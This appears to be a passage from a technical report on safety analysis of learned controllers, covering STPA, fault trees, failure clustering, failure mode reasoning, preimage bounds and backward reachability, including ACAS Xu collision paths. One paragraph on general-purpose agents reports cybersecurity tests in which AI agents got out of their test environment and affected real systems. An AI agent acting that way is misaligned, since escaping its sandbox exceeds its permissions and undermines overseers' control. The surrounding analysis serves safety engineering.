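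Salay and colleagues are right about the output, since an analyst can put "valve position too low" into an existing fault tree without knowing whether a network or a program calculates the position. But this does not help the analyst find the conditions that lead to the wrong output. With a program, the analyst can trace the output back to a condition that people can read and compare with the specification. Salay and colleagues also point out in the same paper that a training set is an incomplete substitute for a specification, and that some functions, such as recognizing a pedestrian, may be impossible to specify fully.

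Salay and colleagues also accept that harm can occur without a malfunction. A driver who trusts automated steering too much may stop watching the road, and may gradually lose the skill to take over. They recommend that the standard widen its definition of a hazard to cover such harm. This brings their position closer to STPA than a reader would expect from their argument about outputs.

The claim that nothing failed in these accidents depends on what "failure" means. Under the IEC's definition, a mistake in a specification is a systematic failure, and after the Warsaw crash Airbus reduced the threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. When a neural network closes the valve during swell and the boiler runs short of water, Salay and colleagues would call this an incorrect output, while Barrett and colleagues would say that the network works exactly as trained.

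Fault trees are also less limited than this criticism implies. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, define them as combining "events or conditions", and a condition can be perfectly normal. The boiler's list of dangerous combinations already contains such conditions, since a faulty pressure sensor is dangerous there only while two level sensors are healthy. The swell accident fits into a tree just as easily:

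```
Network shuts off water while the drum is losing it
  AND
    Steam demand rises suddenly            (normal operation)
    Bubbles raise the level reading        (normal physics)
    Network closes valve at high level     (learned behaviour)
```

The tree also shows where to intervene, because preventing any one of the three conditions prevents the accident. However, an analyst has to think of swell before adding it to the tree, and is unlikely to do so by going through the parts and asking how each could break. Asking when closing the valve would be dangerous gives the analyst a better chance. STPA's advantage is that it makes analysts ask such questions, and a fault tree can record the answers.

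STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a safety function meets its SIL. It also depends on its analysts' judgement, as the estimates for the ammonia store did. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues chose STPA over fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP for AI agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), but they warn that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. An engineer can use STPA to look for dangerous situations and a fault tree to calculate how likely they are. One paper in the STPA survey combines the two for a group of mobile robots.

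### A comparison with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested whether STPA's questions produce better results. They recruited 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, 16 of them in master's programmes, and randomly divided them into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Each group used a different method for each system, and each method was used once on each system. The students had two hours of training in a method and then up to two hours to write the safety requirements for the software.

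| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of all types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. STPA took significantly longer than the other two methods but still produced the most requirements per minute. The students found no significant difference in how easy the three methods were to understand or use.

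Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the first column by dividing what each method produced by the total from all three methods. They call the result "recall", which suggests the share of existing hazards that a method finds, but anything all three methods missed would not lower any of the scores. The three shares also add up to exactly 1, and the sum would be higher if the total counted a requirement found by two methods only once. The groups could hardly have analysed the same train door without ever agreeing, so the total probably includes duplicates. In that case, 0.443 means that the STPA groups wrote 44% of all the entries, and a method could improve its score by splitting one requirement into two.

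The task also favoured STPA, which normally produces a list of requirements. A fault tree covers one chosen event in depth, so students who did it well would still have a short list. The results also come from only nine group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner develop software for STPA. The experiment is decent evidence that STPA prompts beginners to write down more requirements, of more kinds, about conventional software. None of the three systems had a learned component, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods would find the regions where a network goes wrong.

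### Letting the failures sort themselves

Developers can also run the controller, collect its failures and have a computer group similar ones together. This grouping, called clustering, does not require anyone to name the failures in advance.

Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, tried this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They randomly altered a quarter of the pixels in each image, which reduced accuracy from 99% to 40%. They then grouped the images by the activity inside the network and the size of its errors. This produced between 37 and 41 groups of failures, depending on the images used, and these groups contained about 62% of the altered images. Three of the groups consisted of fives that the network tended to read as eights. These three differed in which neurons were active and were identified only by number (30, 40 and 47). A correction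 based on the groups nevertheless raised accuracy on newly altered images from 41% to 60%.

Newer methods use language models to supply the names. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, start from recordings of robots that failed. Their program keeps the images in which the scene changes noticeably before and after the failure. A model that can interpret images describes what probably went wrong, and a language model sorts these explanations into groups. The program repeats the sorting with differently worded instructions, merges the results, and then assigns each recording to a group or marks the recording as an outlier.

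Gupta and colleagues first tested this on 100 simulated kitchen tasks in which robots had failed, for example by dropping a pot or using the wrong container. Experts had already sorted these failures into eight types, and the program found all eight, though a language model judged whether the types matched. The program's explanations of individual failures were less reliable, agreeing with the experts' in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of cases with a real robot.

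Another of their tests is closer to a learned controller in a plant. A neural network steered a wheeled robot through a simulated office, using camera images, its own speed and the position of its goal. The program sorted the collisions into groups such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps. Unlike "speed too high", these groups describe conditions in which the network fails, so developers can act on them. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 more training samples in places with these features, and retraining cut the share of failed runs from 46% to 18%. Retraining with the same number of samples from all over the building cut it only to 34%.

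They also gave the list to a model that watched for impending collisions. With the list, the model's detection score in a different building rose from 40.5 to 50.0, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed collisions and false alarms. That is still too low to protect people from a moving machine.

### Why the list may still be incomplete

The program found all eight types in the kitchen test, which shows that it can reproduce the experts' list for those recordings, but the robot may also fail in ways that are not on the list. Gupta and colleagues say that there is no single correct way to sort failures, and that the models can give plausible but wrong explanations.

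Even the number of groups depends on the method. *DISEIL* (2026) describes a system that sorts a robot's failures to decide which demonstrations it needs next. When the robot had to push a block into a marked position, the system found three kinds of failure: the robot left the block almost upside down, never made proper contact with it, or gave up partway. The paper warns that three "is not the number of failure modes", but the number selected most often using a measure of how well the groups are separated. The selected number varied from one round of training to the next.

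A more basic limit is that clustering can only sort failures that have already happened. Suppose a controller has 100 separate regions in which it fails, and enters each of them once in 100,000 runs, so that it fails once in every 1,000 runs overall. After 10,000 runs, the developers would have about ten failures to examine, and even perfect sorting would leave about 90 of the 100 regions off the list.

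A team can use statistics to estimate roughly how likely it is that the next failure will be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out that this chance is about equal to the share of past observations that are the only one of their kind. If a team has 200 failures and ten of them are alone in their groups, the chance is about 10 in 200, or 5%. But a program that makes finer distinctions will produce more groups with a single member, which raises the estimate. The estimate also assumes that the controller keeps working under the same conditions. If the boiler starts to supply a second factory with sudden peaks in demand, the old records may contain no example of what happens next.

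Testing more widely reduces the risk of such surprises, but Burton notes that developers cannot sample every input in most safety-relevant applications. To show that no region is missing, they would need a calculation that covers every input within stated limits. That calculation must also begin with a definition of a wrong output, which an engineer can write for the feedwater valve.

### Agents with an open list of outputs

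It is difficult even to list the ways a general-purpose AI agent can fail. In such an agent, a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or writing and running its own programs. Descriptions such as "too high" and "too low" do not apply to most of these actions, and new combinations of tools create new ways to cause harm. Pan and colleagues also count some successful tasks as failures, for example if the agent reached the right answer through unsafe tool calls. They cite cybersecurity tests in which agents got out of their test environment and affected real systems.

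The four types of unsafe control action still apply to an agent, but the analyst has to list commands and contexts that are both open-ended. Carlucci and colleagues deal with this by staying at a high level. In their analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company, they define six losses and eight hazards, such as safeguards that do not match the model's abilities, and call the results exploratory rather than exhaustive. Barrett and colleagues do not yet fully cover systems that have several agents or modify themselves, and they leave open whether their framework could apply to artificial general intelligence.

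Engineers can make the list of outputs finite again by restricting what the agent may do. Pan and colleagues recommend an independent check that compares every proposed action with the tools, targets and access rights the task requires. An agent that may only read the boiler's records and suggest a valve position between 0 and 100% has almost as few ways to fail as the feedwater network. If it may also send free-text instructions to the operators, it can send one to open the wrong valve.

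## Applying failure mode reasoning to a neural network

Once engineers have listed a controller's wrong outputs, they still have to find the inputs that lead to each one. Failure mode reasoning (FMR) does this for function block programs, using a rule for each type of block. A ReLU network has only two types of block, the weighted sum and the ReLU, so an engineer can try FMR on it too. The small network below is invented, and its analysis is original to this report.

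### A trip network with three neurons

Two sensors measure the same pressure in bar and give the readings x1 and x2. The network shuts the plant down (trips) when o is greater than zero:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 20)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h3 = max(0, x2 - x1)
o  = h1 - 2*h2 - 2*h3
```

If the readings are equal, h2 and h3 are zero and the network trips exactly when the pressure is above 10 bar. If they differ, h2 or h3 lowers o, so disagreement between the sensors makes a trip less likely. Training could produce such weights if the scoring formula penalized spurious trips.

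The rules for the two blocks follow from the ones that Jahanian and McIver publish for addition and subtraction. A weighted sum can be too low if an input with a positive weight is too low or an input with a negative weight is too high. A ReLU's output can be too low only if its input is too low. For a missed trip, working backwards gives:

```
o too low    <-  h1 too low  OR  h2 too high  OR  h3 too high
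h1 too low   <-  x1 too low   OR  x2 too low
h2 too high  <-  x1 too high  OR  x2 too low
h3 too high  <-  x2 too high  OR  x1 too low
```

The result is "x1 too low or x1 too high or x2 too low or x2 too high", which is every deviation of either sensor. No cause is missing from this list, but an engineer could have written it without looking at the network.

The sizes of the errors are more informative. Suppose the true pressure is 11 bar and sensor 2 is correct. If sensor 1 reads d bar too high, o = 2 − d, so the network misses the trip when d is at least 2. If sensor 1 reads e bar too low, o = 2 − 3e for errors up to 2 bar, and an error of 0.67 bar is enough. The tolerance grows with the pressure:

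| True pressure (bar) | Trip missed if one sensor reads too high by at least | Trip missed if one sensor reads too low by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.7 |

All four deviations are real causes here, but FMR would give the same list even if some were not. If the two weights of −2 were −0.1, a sensor reading too high could never prevent a trip, because its error would add more to h1 than the disagreement takes away. FMR would still list high readings as causes, because its rules use only the signs of the weights, which would be unchanged.

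For spurious trips, the list is wrong. Working backwards from "o too high" again gives all four deviations as causes, each sufficient on its own. But if the true pressure is 9 bar and one sensor reads d bar too high, h1 is at most d while the disagreement subtracts 2d, so o never becomes positive. A spurious trip requires both sensors to read too high, so the fault tree needs an AND gate over two events instead of the OR gate over four that FMR would produce.

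The network also violates the cut-set assumption that a further failure never undoes the effect of earlier ones. At 11 bar, one sensor reading 0.8 bar too low prevents the trip. If the other sensor then drifts low by the same amount, the sensors agree again, o rises to 0.4 and the network trips.

### Why function blocks are easier

Most function blocks respond to an input in one direction. For example, raising an input of an average, a comparison with an upper limit or a logical OR never lowers the output. In a neural network, an input usually reaches the output along several paths, and the sign of each path is the product of the signs of its weights. If one path is positive and another negative, FMR reports the input as both too high and too low.

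This is likely even in a small network. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 12 neurons and its weights have random signs. The chance that all 12 paths from a given sensor have the same sign is 1 in 2,048. Trained weights are not random, but ordinary training does nothing to make the signs agree.

A published teaching example shows the same effect. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of ways to prove properties of neural networks, use this one:

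```
z1 = max(0, x1 + x2)        z2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
z3 = max(0, z1 + 3*z2)      z4 = max(0, -z1 + 2*z2)
y1 = z3                     y2 = -2*z3 - z4
```

Working backwards from "y2 too low" gives all four deviations of x1 and x2 as possible causes. But calculating y2 for every combination of active neurons shows that raising x1 never raises y2, so "x1 too low" is a false cause. It appears because z1 has a negative weight in z4, but the other paths from x1 to y2 always outweigh that one.

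### Networks built to respond in one direction

FMR gives useful answers for a monotone network if the signs of the weights show that the network is monotone. In such a network, raising a given input can only move the output in one direction. The simplest way to build one is to forbid negative weights. A missed trip then has only two causes, x1 too low or x2 too low, as in the averaging program for the gas pipe.

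The signs matter because a function can be monotone while its weights have mixed signs. In the gas pipe network that computes the larger of two readings as max(0, i1 − i2) + max(0, i2), the output never falls when i2 rises. But i2 has a negative weight in the first neuron, so FMR would list "i2 too high" as a cause of a missed trip.

Forbidding negative weights limits the functions a network can represent. A ReLU network without them is convex, so its output halfway between two inputs is at most the average of its outputs at those inputs. Suppose the designers want a trip exactly when both sensors read over 10 bar. The network must not trip at readings of 4 and 20, or at 20 and 4. Because it is convex, it then cannot trip halfway between them, at 12 and 12, where it should. Adding a block that takes the smaller of two values removes this limit, and the block's output still never falls when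 an input rises.

Any monotone network has another drawback. If readings of 11 and 9 bar cause a trip, readings of 400 and 9 must also cause one, even if 400 bar is so far outside the sensor's range that it obviously means a broken wire. Engineers can put an ordinary function block in front of the network to reject impossible readings. The restriction to monotone behavior is often worth accepting for a trip function, because a higher pressure should rarely be a reason to keep the plant running. But a robot that has to pass an obstacle on the left from some positions and on the right from others cannot use a controller of this type.

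Monotone networks also make it easy to check a range of magnitudes. An engineer can find out whether any readings between 11 and 15 bar could leave the valve open by running the network once, with both readings at 11 bar.

### Calculating the dangerous inputs exactly

For a network with mixed signs, the exact counterpart of FMR is computing the preimage of the wrong output. For a missed trip, the preimage is every pair of readings that gives o ≤ 0.

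Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the whole network is a single weighted sum, and the inputs that produce this pattern form a region with flat sides. The trip network's three ReLUs have eight patterns, but h2 and h3 cannot both be on, and both are off only when the readings are equal. That leaves four regions, and in the two where the readings add up to 20 or less, the network never trips. In the other two:

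```
if x1 >= x2:   o = 3*x2 - x1 - 20
if x2 >= x1:   o = 3*x1 - x2 - 20
```

The network therefore trips exactly when three times the lower reading exceeds the higher reading by more than 20. An engineer can see directly from this rule that the plant keeps running when, for example, the sensors read 16 and 30 bar, although both are well over the limit. The list of four deviations does not reveal this design fault.

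Larger networks have far more regions. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes an exact method that passes a set of inputs forwards through the network, splits it wherever a ReLU could be either on or off, and traces every unsafe output back to its region of inputs. Because the number of sets can double with every ReLU, Yang and colleagues first run a quick, conservative check and discard any set that is certainly safe. This made their method five times faster and halved its memory use, but the worst case is still exponential.

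In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier exact method by Matoba and Fleuret on a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. On average it took 6,352 seconds (about one and three-quarter hours) and returned 131 regions. They left it out of their tests on larger controllers because it could not handle networks of that size. Computing an exact preimage is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

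### Enclosing the dangerous inputs

Most current methods approximate the set of dangerous inputs, with a guarantee. A safety argument needs an outer approximation, which contains all the dangerous inputs and perhaps some harmless ones, so every input outside it is proven safe. An inner approximation may omit some dangerous inputs but contains no harmless ones, so it gives developers definite failures to fix.

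Kotha, Brix and colleagues compute outer approximations with an algorithm called INVPROP (*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, 2023). It starts with rough limits on each neuron. For example, the sum s entering a ReLU might lie between −4 and 6. The true output h is zero up to s = 0 and then rises to 6. INVPROP replaces this bent line with the triangle formed by the bent line and the straight line joining its ends, h = 0.6(s + 4). All the conditions are now linear, so the algorithm can quickly calculate limits on the inputs. But the triangle also contains impossible values, such as h = 2.4 at s = 0, which make the outer approximation too large.

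INVPROP then uses the condition on the output, such as o ≤ 0, to narrow the limits on neurons in all earlier layers. Narrower limits give smaller triangles, which allow still narrower limits, so the algorithm repeats the calculation. In one test, this repetition made the enclosure about 10,000 times smaller. INVPROP can also divide the inputs into parts and enclose the dangerous inputs in each part separately.

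Division matters when the dangerous region has an awkward shape. Kotha and colleagues enclosed one such region for a network with two inputs and hidden layers of 200 neurons:

| Method | Size of enclosure (true region = 1) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimization, one enclosure | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP, one enclosure | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, inputs divided into four parts | 1.14 | 12 s |

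The exact optimization is still 47% too large because a single enclosure without dents cannot follow a dented region.

Results for controllers are good, but the networks tested are small. Kotha and colleagues used their method, INVPROP, on a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons that moves a point along a line. They looked for the states from which the point would hit an obstacle ten control steps later. In 18 seconds, INVPROP computed a region that contains all of these states and is 1.46 times their true size. The best earlier method took 43 seconds, and its region was about 4,000 times the true size. For a simulated drone with six state variables and a network of 73 neurons, INVPROP took 214 seconds for a single control step.

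Kotha and colleagues also tested INVPROP on an image recognition network with 167,000 neurons, but for a much narrower task. They used the output condition to help prove that small changes to particular images would not alter the result, and did not map the network's dangerous inputs. On the 116 hardest cases, an existing tool completed 48 proofs and INVPROP completed six more.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

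*PREMAP2*, a newer tool, computes both inner and outer approximations. It splits the problem at individual ReLUs, choosing those whose triangles cause the most error. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) tested it on five learned controllers in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, stopping each run when it reached a target accuracy or after ten minutes.

| Controller | Share of true region covered (inner) | Time | Size of enclosure (outer, true region = 1) | Time |
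|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.00 | 0.2 s | 1.02 | 0.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.96 | 0.8 s | 1.06 | 0.1 s |
| Moon lander | 0.75 | 30 s | 1.20 | 1.6 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.78 | 21 s | 1.24 | 3.1 s |
| Aircraft joining a formation | 0.47 | 596 s | 1.24 | 2.1 s |

The outer approximations, which a safety argument needs, took only seconds to compute. The percentages are estimates from random samples, but they don't affect the guarantee that nothing dangerous lies outside the enclosure.

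Marzari and colleagues give up certainty for speed. Their program uses decision trees to propose box-shaped regions, then tests random points in each box. If 1,379 points all give the output in question, there is 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box does. On the formation task, with a wider range of inputs than Björklund and colleagues used, the program covered 90% of the region in 66 seconds, while the original PREMAP covered 79% in 656 seconds. The remaining 10% could contain a separate dangerous region. The program's theoretical coverage guarantee also assumes that no region is smaller than a certain size, so the program is better suited to finding faults than to proving there are none.

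In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) use an enclosure of the unsafe inputs to speed up ordinary verification. They express the inputs and outputs with the same underlying variables, so a condition on the output becomes a condition on the input. In their small worked example, a single step proves seven-eighths of the inputs safe, so only the rest need further analysis. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies the idea to training. It describes how to find regions where a network meant to certify safe states violates the certificate's conditions, and how to use those regions to guide further training.

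The most recent of these methods, from *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026), works with networks whose neurons apply polynomials instead of ReLUs, and computes inner and outer approximations in the same run. Where it can prove that a neuron's output only rises or only falls over the relevant range, it inverts the neuron to narrow its possible inputs. It also splits neurons in a way that produces at most 11 cases for five neurons, instead of 243. Albool and Shoukry applied the method to a simplified model of a simulated running robot and to a polynomial copy of part of a small language model. The guarantees cover only the simplified model and the copy. Albool and Shoukry tested how well these matched the originals, but did not prove a match.

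Another approach is to design the network so that its preimage is easy to calculate. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, build a predictor from components whose output rises with distance from a learned centre, and take the smallest output. Suppose one component has its centre at 5 bar and outputs the square of the distance. Its output is at most 9 exactly when the pressure is between 2 and 8 bar. With several components and inputs, the preimage of such a limit is a union of ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that enough components can approximate any continuous function. But the method does not apply to an existing ReLU network, so an engineer has to train this predictor from the start.

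Hess and Feuerriegel also point out that their preimage is exact for the learned predictor, which may differ from the function it was meant to learn. The same caveat applies to every method above.

### The missing intended function

FMR compares f(m), the program's output for the reported readings, with f(a), its output for the true values, so it assumes that the program f is correct. For a function block program, engineers can check this separately against the specification. For a learned controller, FMR should instead compare f(m) with g(a), where g is the intended function. This reformulation is original to this report and goes beyond Jahanian and McIver's proposal.

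A fourth neuron in the trip network shows the difference:

```
h4 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 60)
o  = h1 - 2*h2 - 2*h3 - 2*h4
```

With equal readings, this network trips between 10 and 50 bar and stays silent from 50 bar upwards. If the training records stop at 30 bar, h4 is zero for all of them, and no test on those records can distinguish the new network from the old one. Let g be "trip whenever the true pressure is over 10 bar":

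| True pressure | Readings | Intended, g(a) | With accurate readings, f(a) | Actual, f(m) | Result under FMR | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20, 20 | trip | trip | trip | correct | correct |
| 11 | 13, 11 | trip | trip | no trip | missed trip | missed trip |
| 55 | 55, 55 | trip | no trip | no trip | correct | missed trip |
| 55 | 45, 45 | trip | no trip | trip | spurious trip | correct |

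In the third row, FMR counts the network's most dangerous fault as correct because no sensor has failed. In the fourth, two sensor errors happen to cancel the learned fault, so the action is right, but FMR reports it as a failure.

Given g, an engineer can search for every combination of true pressure p and plausible readings for which f(m) differs from g(a). Suppose each sensor is accurate to within 0.5 bar. For the original three-neuron network, the worst case is one sensor reading 0.5 bar too low and the other 0.5 bar too high. The rule for a trip becomes 3(p − 0.5) − (p + 0.5) > 20, so the network certainly trips above 11 bar. A similar calculation shows that it cannot trip at or below 9.5 bar. Engineers can compare these figures with the margin between normal operation and danger, which they cannot do with "x1 too low".

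### What can stand in for it

People often train a network because they cannot write g down. The training records give g's value only at the recorded inputs, and a reward formula may not give it at all. But a proof requires only a statement about part of g, and engineers can write several kinds of these for the trip network.

| Partial specification | Statement | Does it expose the silence above 50 bar? |
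|---|---|---|
| Safety property | If both readings are over 11 bar and at most 1 bar apart, trip | Yes |
| Local robustness | Within 0.5 bar of each training record, give the same answer as for the record | No |
| Relation between inputs | If the network trips, it also trips when both readings rise equally | Yes |
| Reference program | When the readings agree, do the same as the comparing program with a 10-bar limit | Yes |

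A safety property combines a range of inputs with a set of forbidden outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write this as a precondition and a postcondition, the form that most preimage tools accept. The engineer only has to know which valve positions or steering angles are unacceptable, not which one is best. The feedwater contract is a safety property that forbids the valve from moving towards shut while steam flow greatly exceeds water flow.

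Local robustness is popular for image recognition because nobody can define a stop sign in pixels, but it is reasonable to require that a network still recognise a slightly altered one. It works less well for a pressure limit. A record at 10.2 bar requires a trip, but its neighbourhood includes 9.8 bar, where a trip would be wrong. Local robustness also does not cover inputs far from any record, and the fault above 50 bar is at least 20 bar from the nearest record.

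An engineer can check a relation between inputs without knowing the correct outputs, because the check compares the network's outputs with each other. The engineer analyses two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of neurons in the analysis. The check finds inconsistent behaviour, but a network that never trips would pass it.

A reference program comes closest to a full g, but Yang and colleagues note that a safe reference model is usually unavailable. They repair networks without one. For aircraft collision avoidance, they had the training data and added unsafe inputs to it, pairing each with the safe output nearest to the network's own. For a rocket lander trained by reinforcement learning, they started training runs from unsafe states and penalized unsafe actions through the reward. They repaired all their test networks with little loss of performance. But both kinds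 of repair enforce only the listed properties, so a rocket can avoid a forbidden thrust setting and still choose a poor one.

None of the four statements in the table specifies what the trip network should do when one sensor reads 16 bar and the other reads 30. An engineer can easily add "trip if both readings are over 10 bar", and the original network would fail that test. At 8 and 30 bar the choice is harder, because tripping protects against a sensor stuck low, while waiting avoids a shutdown caused by a sensor stuck high. A preimage tool can show which choice the network has learned, but somebody responsible for the plant has to decide which is right.

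## Working backwards from a hazard when the controller runs in a loop

A trip network can cause an accident with a single wrong output, so the preimage of that output contains every dangerous combination of readings. This is rarely true of a controller that adjusts a valve all day. Suppose a feedwater network makes one decision every ten seconds. Between decisions, steam removes 4% of the drum's capacity, and the network can add anything from 0 to 10%. If it adds nothing once when the drum is half full, the level drops to 46%, and later decisions can make up the loss. But if it adds 3.9% every time instead of 4%, the drum falls from 50% to 20% in 300 decisions, or 50 minutes.

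When a neural network controls a plant in a loop, the top event has to be a set of plant states, such as "the level is at or below 20%". In backward reachability, the analyst computes which levels would become unsafe after one decision by the network, then which levels lead to those, and so on. If none of the resulting sets contains a state in which the plant can start, the network cannot cause the hazard within the number of decisions traced back.

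### One backward step

Running a neural network in reverse is impractical, because a ReLU output of zero matches infinitely many inputs. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid the problem with a three-part step that only ever runs the network's analysis forwards. Take a network with a single ReLU that adds the full 10% at low levels and less as the drum fills:

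```
Plant:     next level = x - 4 + u       (u from 0 to 10)
Network:   u = 10 - max(0, 0.5*(x - 16))
Hazard:    next level <= 20

1. Any allowed action:      x - 4 + 0 <= 20             so x <= 24
2. Network from 0 to 24:    10 - x/6 <= u <= 10
3. Both conditions:         x - 4 + (10 - x/6) <= 20    so x <= 16.8
```

In the first part, the analyst leaves out the network. Even with the valve shut, the drum can reach 20% only from a level of 24% or less, so the analyst can rule out higher levels. In the second part, a tool bounds the network's output over the remaining range with one straight line above it and one below. In the third part, the analyst keeps the levels from which some action between the two lines leads to the hazard. With several state variables, a computer finds the smallest and largest possible value of each, which together define a box.

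The true limit in this example is 14%, because the network adds 10% at such low levels and the drum gains 6 points. The levels between 14 and 16.8% are false alarms, caused by the straight line in the second part. But the calculation cannot miss a real cause, since the network's true output always lies between the lines. The result is an outer approximation, usually called an over-approximation in work on control loops. If it overlaps with the states in which the plant can start, the analyst does not yet know whether the danger is real and has to run simulations from the overlap or repeat the calculation more precisely.

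Here the analyst can stop after one step. Every level up to 16.8% is already unsafe, so no level above 20% can ever lead to an unsafe one. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) prove in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* that this shortcut is valid in general. If the set had extended above 20%, it would have become the target of the next backward step.

To prove that a controller reaches a goal, engineers need an inner approximation rather than an outer one. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes an outer approximation of the states that may reach a target and an inner approximation of the states that must reach it.

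### How errors grow over several steps

Each backward step draws a box around all the states that lead to the previous box, even those that lead only to its false alarms, so the excess grows. Rober and colleagues measured this on a standard test problem, an object whose acceleration is set by a network with two layers of five neurons. Calculating one step at a time took 1.35 seconds, and the last box had about 23 times the area of the tightest possible one. When they counted a state only if it could pass through all the later boxes and still reach the target, the ratio fell to 3.7, but the calculation took 3.38 seconds. Their improved algorithm gives a ratio of 5.7 in 0.84 seconds.

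*Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a similar combination for forward analysis. A quick pass finds rough limits for each step, and then a slower pass tracks how the variables depend on each other over time.

In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) give the exact set of states that lead to a target for a ReLU network and a plant with linear equations. Their follow-up, *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023), handles nonlinear plants but has to over-approximate the set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to networks with memory, a kind of component for which failure mode reasoning has no published rule.

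### A robot that can pass on either side

Most tools for control loops work forwards, from the starting states to the states the plant could reach next. Rober and colleagues built an example in which this fails. A network steers a robot above or below a square obstacle, depending on where the robot starts. If it starts somewhere in a small square directly in front of the obstacle, both routes are possible. A forward tool that encloses all possible positions in one box has to include the obstacle between the routes, so it cannot certify the network.

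The backward calculation starts at the obstacle. Because the network steers away from the obstacle, the boxes stay close to it and never touch the starting square. Over nine steps this took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the forward calculation that failed. Splitting the starting square might make the forward calculation work, but the split would have to follow the exact line where the network's steering decision changes, which is hard to find. Rober and colleagues also trained a faulty network that steered the robot into the obstacle from some positions. The fifth and sixth boxes then overlapped the starting square, so the algorithm correctly did not certify the network.

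A second robot, with nonlinear equations, had a fault that nobody had planted. The network sets the robot's heading as an angle from 0 to 2π, where both ends of the scale mean "to the right". The correct angle is close to 0 just above the centre line and close to 2π just below it. A ReLU network's output cannot jump, so between those positions it commands every angle in between, including π, which points left. If the robot is to the right of the obstacle, that heading drives it straight into the obstacle. Rober and colleagues noticed that the backward boxes kept moving further right and traced this to the fault. They could still certify the robot because it started on the left. If they had used a scale from −π to π, the fault would have been on the left too.

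The paper's largest example is a drone with six state variables (position and velocity in three directions) and a network with two layers of 20 neurons each. Dividing the range of each variable into five gave 15,625 pieces, and the proof took 3,796 seconds. Faster software and skipping unnecessary calculations reduced this to 1,365 seconds, and splitting only where the box was loosest reduced it to 28 seconds.

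The proof covers less than it appears to. The model treats motion in the three directions as independent, but in a real drone it is not. The unsafe set also includes only velocities between −1 and 1 in each direction, so flying through the obstacle faster than that would not count as a collision. A fault tree with a badly worded top event can likewise leave out cases of the hazard.

According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm directly solves the backward problem for nonlinear plants. The paper proposes computing a box guaranteed to contain all the states from which the system reaches the target, then searching inside it for the largest region guaranteed to reach the target.

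### Collisions in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed the best turn for every situation and stored the results in a huge table. They then trained 45 neural networks to replace an early version of the table, which take up a thousandth of the space. Researchers have tested many verification tools on these networks, but mostly on single decisions, such as whether a network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead. A correct first turn does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because the system issues a new command every second.

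Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop backwards. They changed the system slightly by rounding positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. Each grid cell then has exactly one command, found by running the network once, so the network's size and structure hardly affect the analysis.

They began with all the states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation, and divided these into 1,267,200 parts. For each part and each possible command, they ran the equations of flight backwards by one second. They then ran the networks on the grid cells this reached and kept only those in which the system would have given that command. The search for each part ends when no earlier states remain, which means that part is safe, or when the aircraft are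 more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where an encounter begins.

The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such paths on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the other aircraft approached from behind on a straight path that would have missed, but the system commanded a turn that brought its own aircraft back into that path. In another, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −π to π. The scale of an angle is the likely cause, as it was for the robot.

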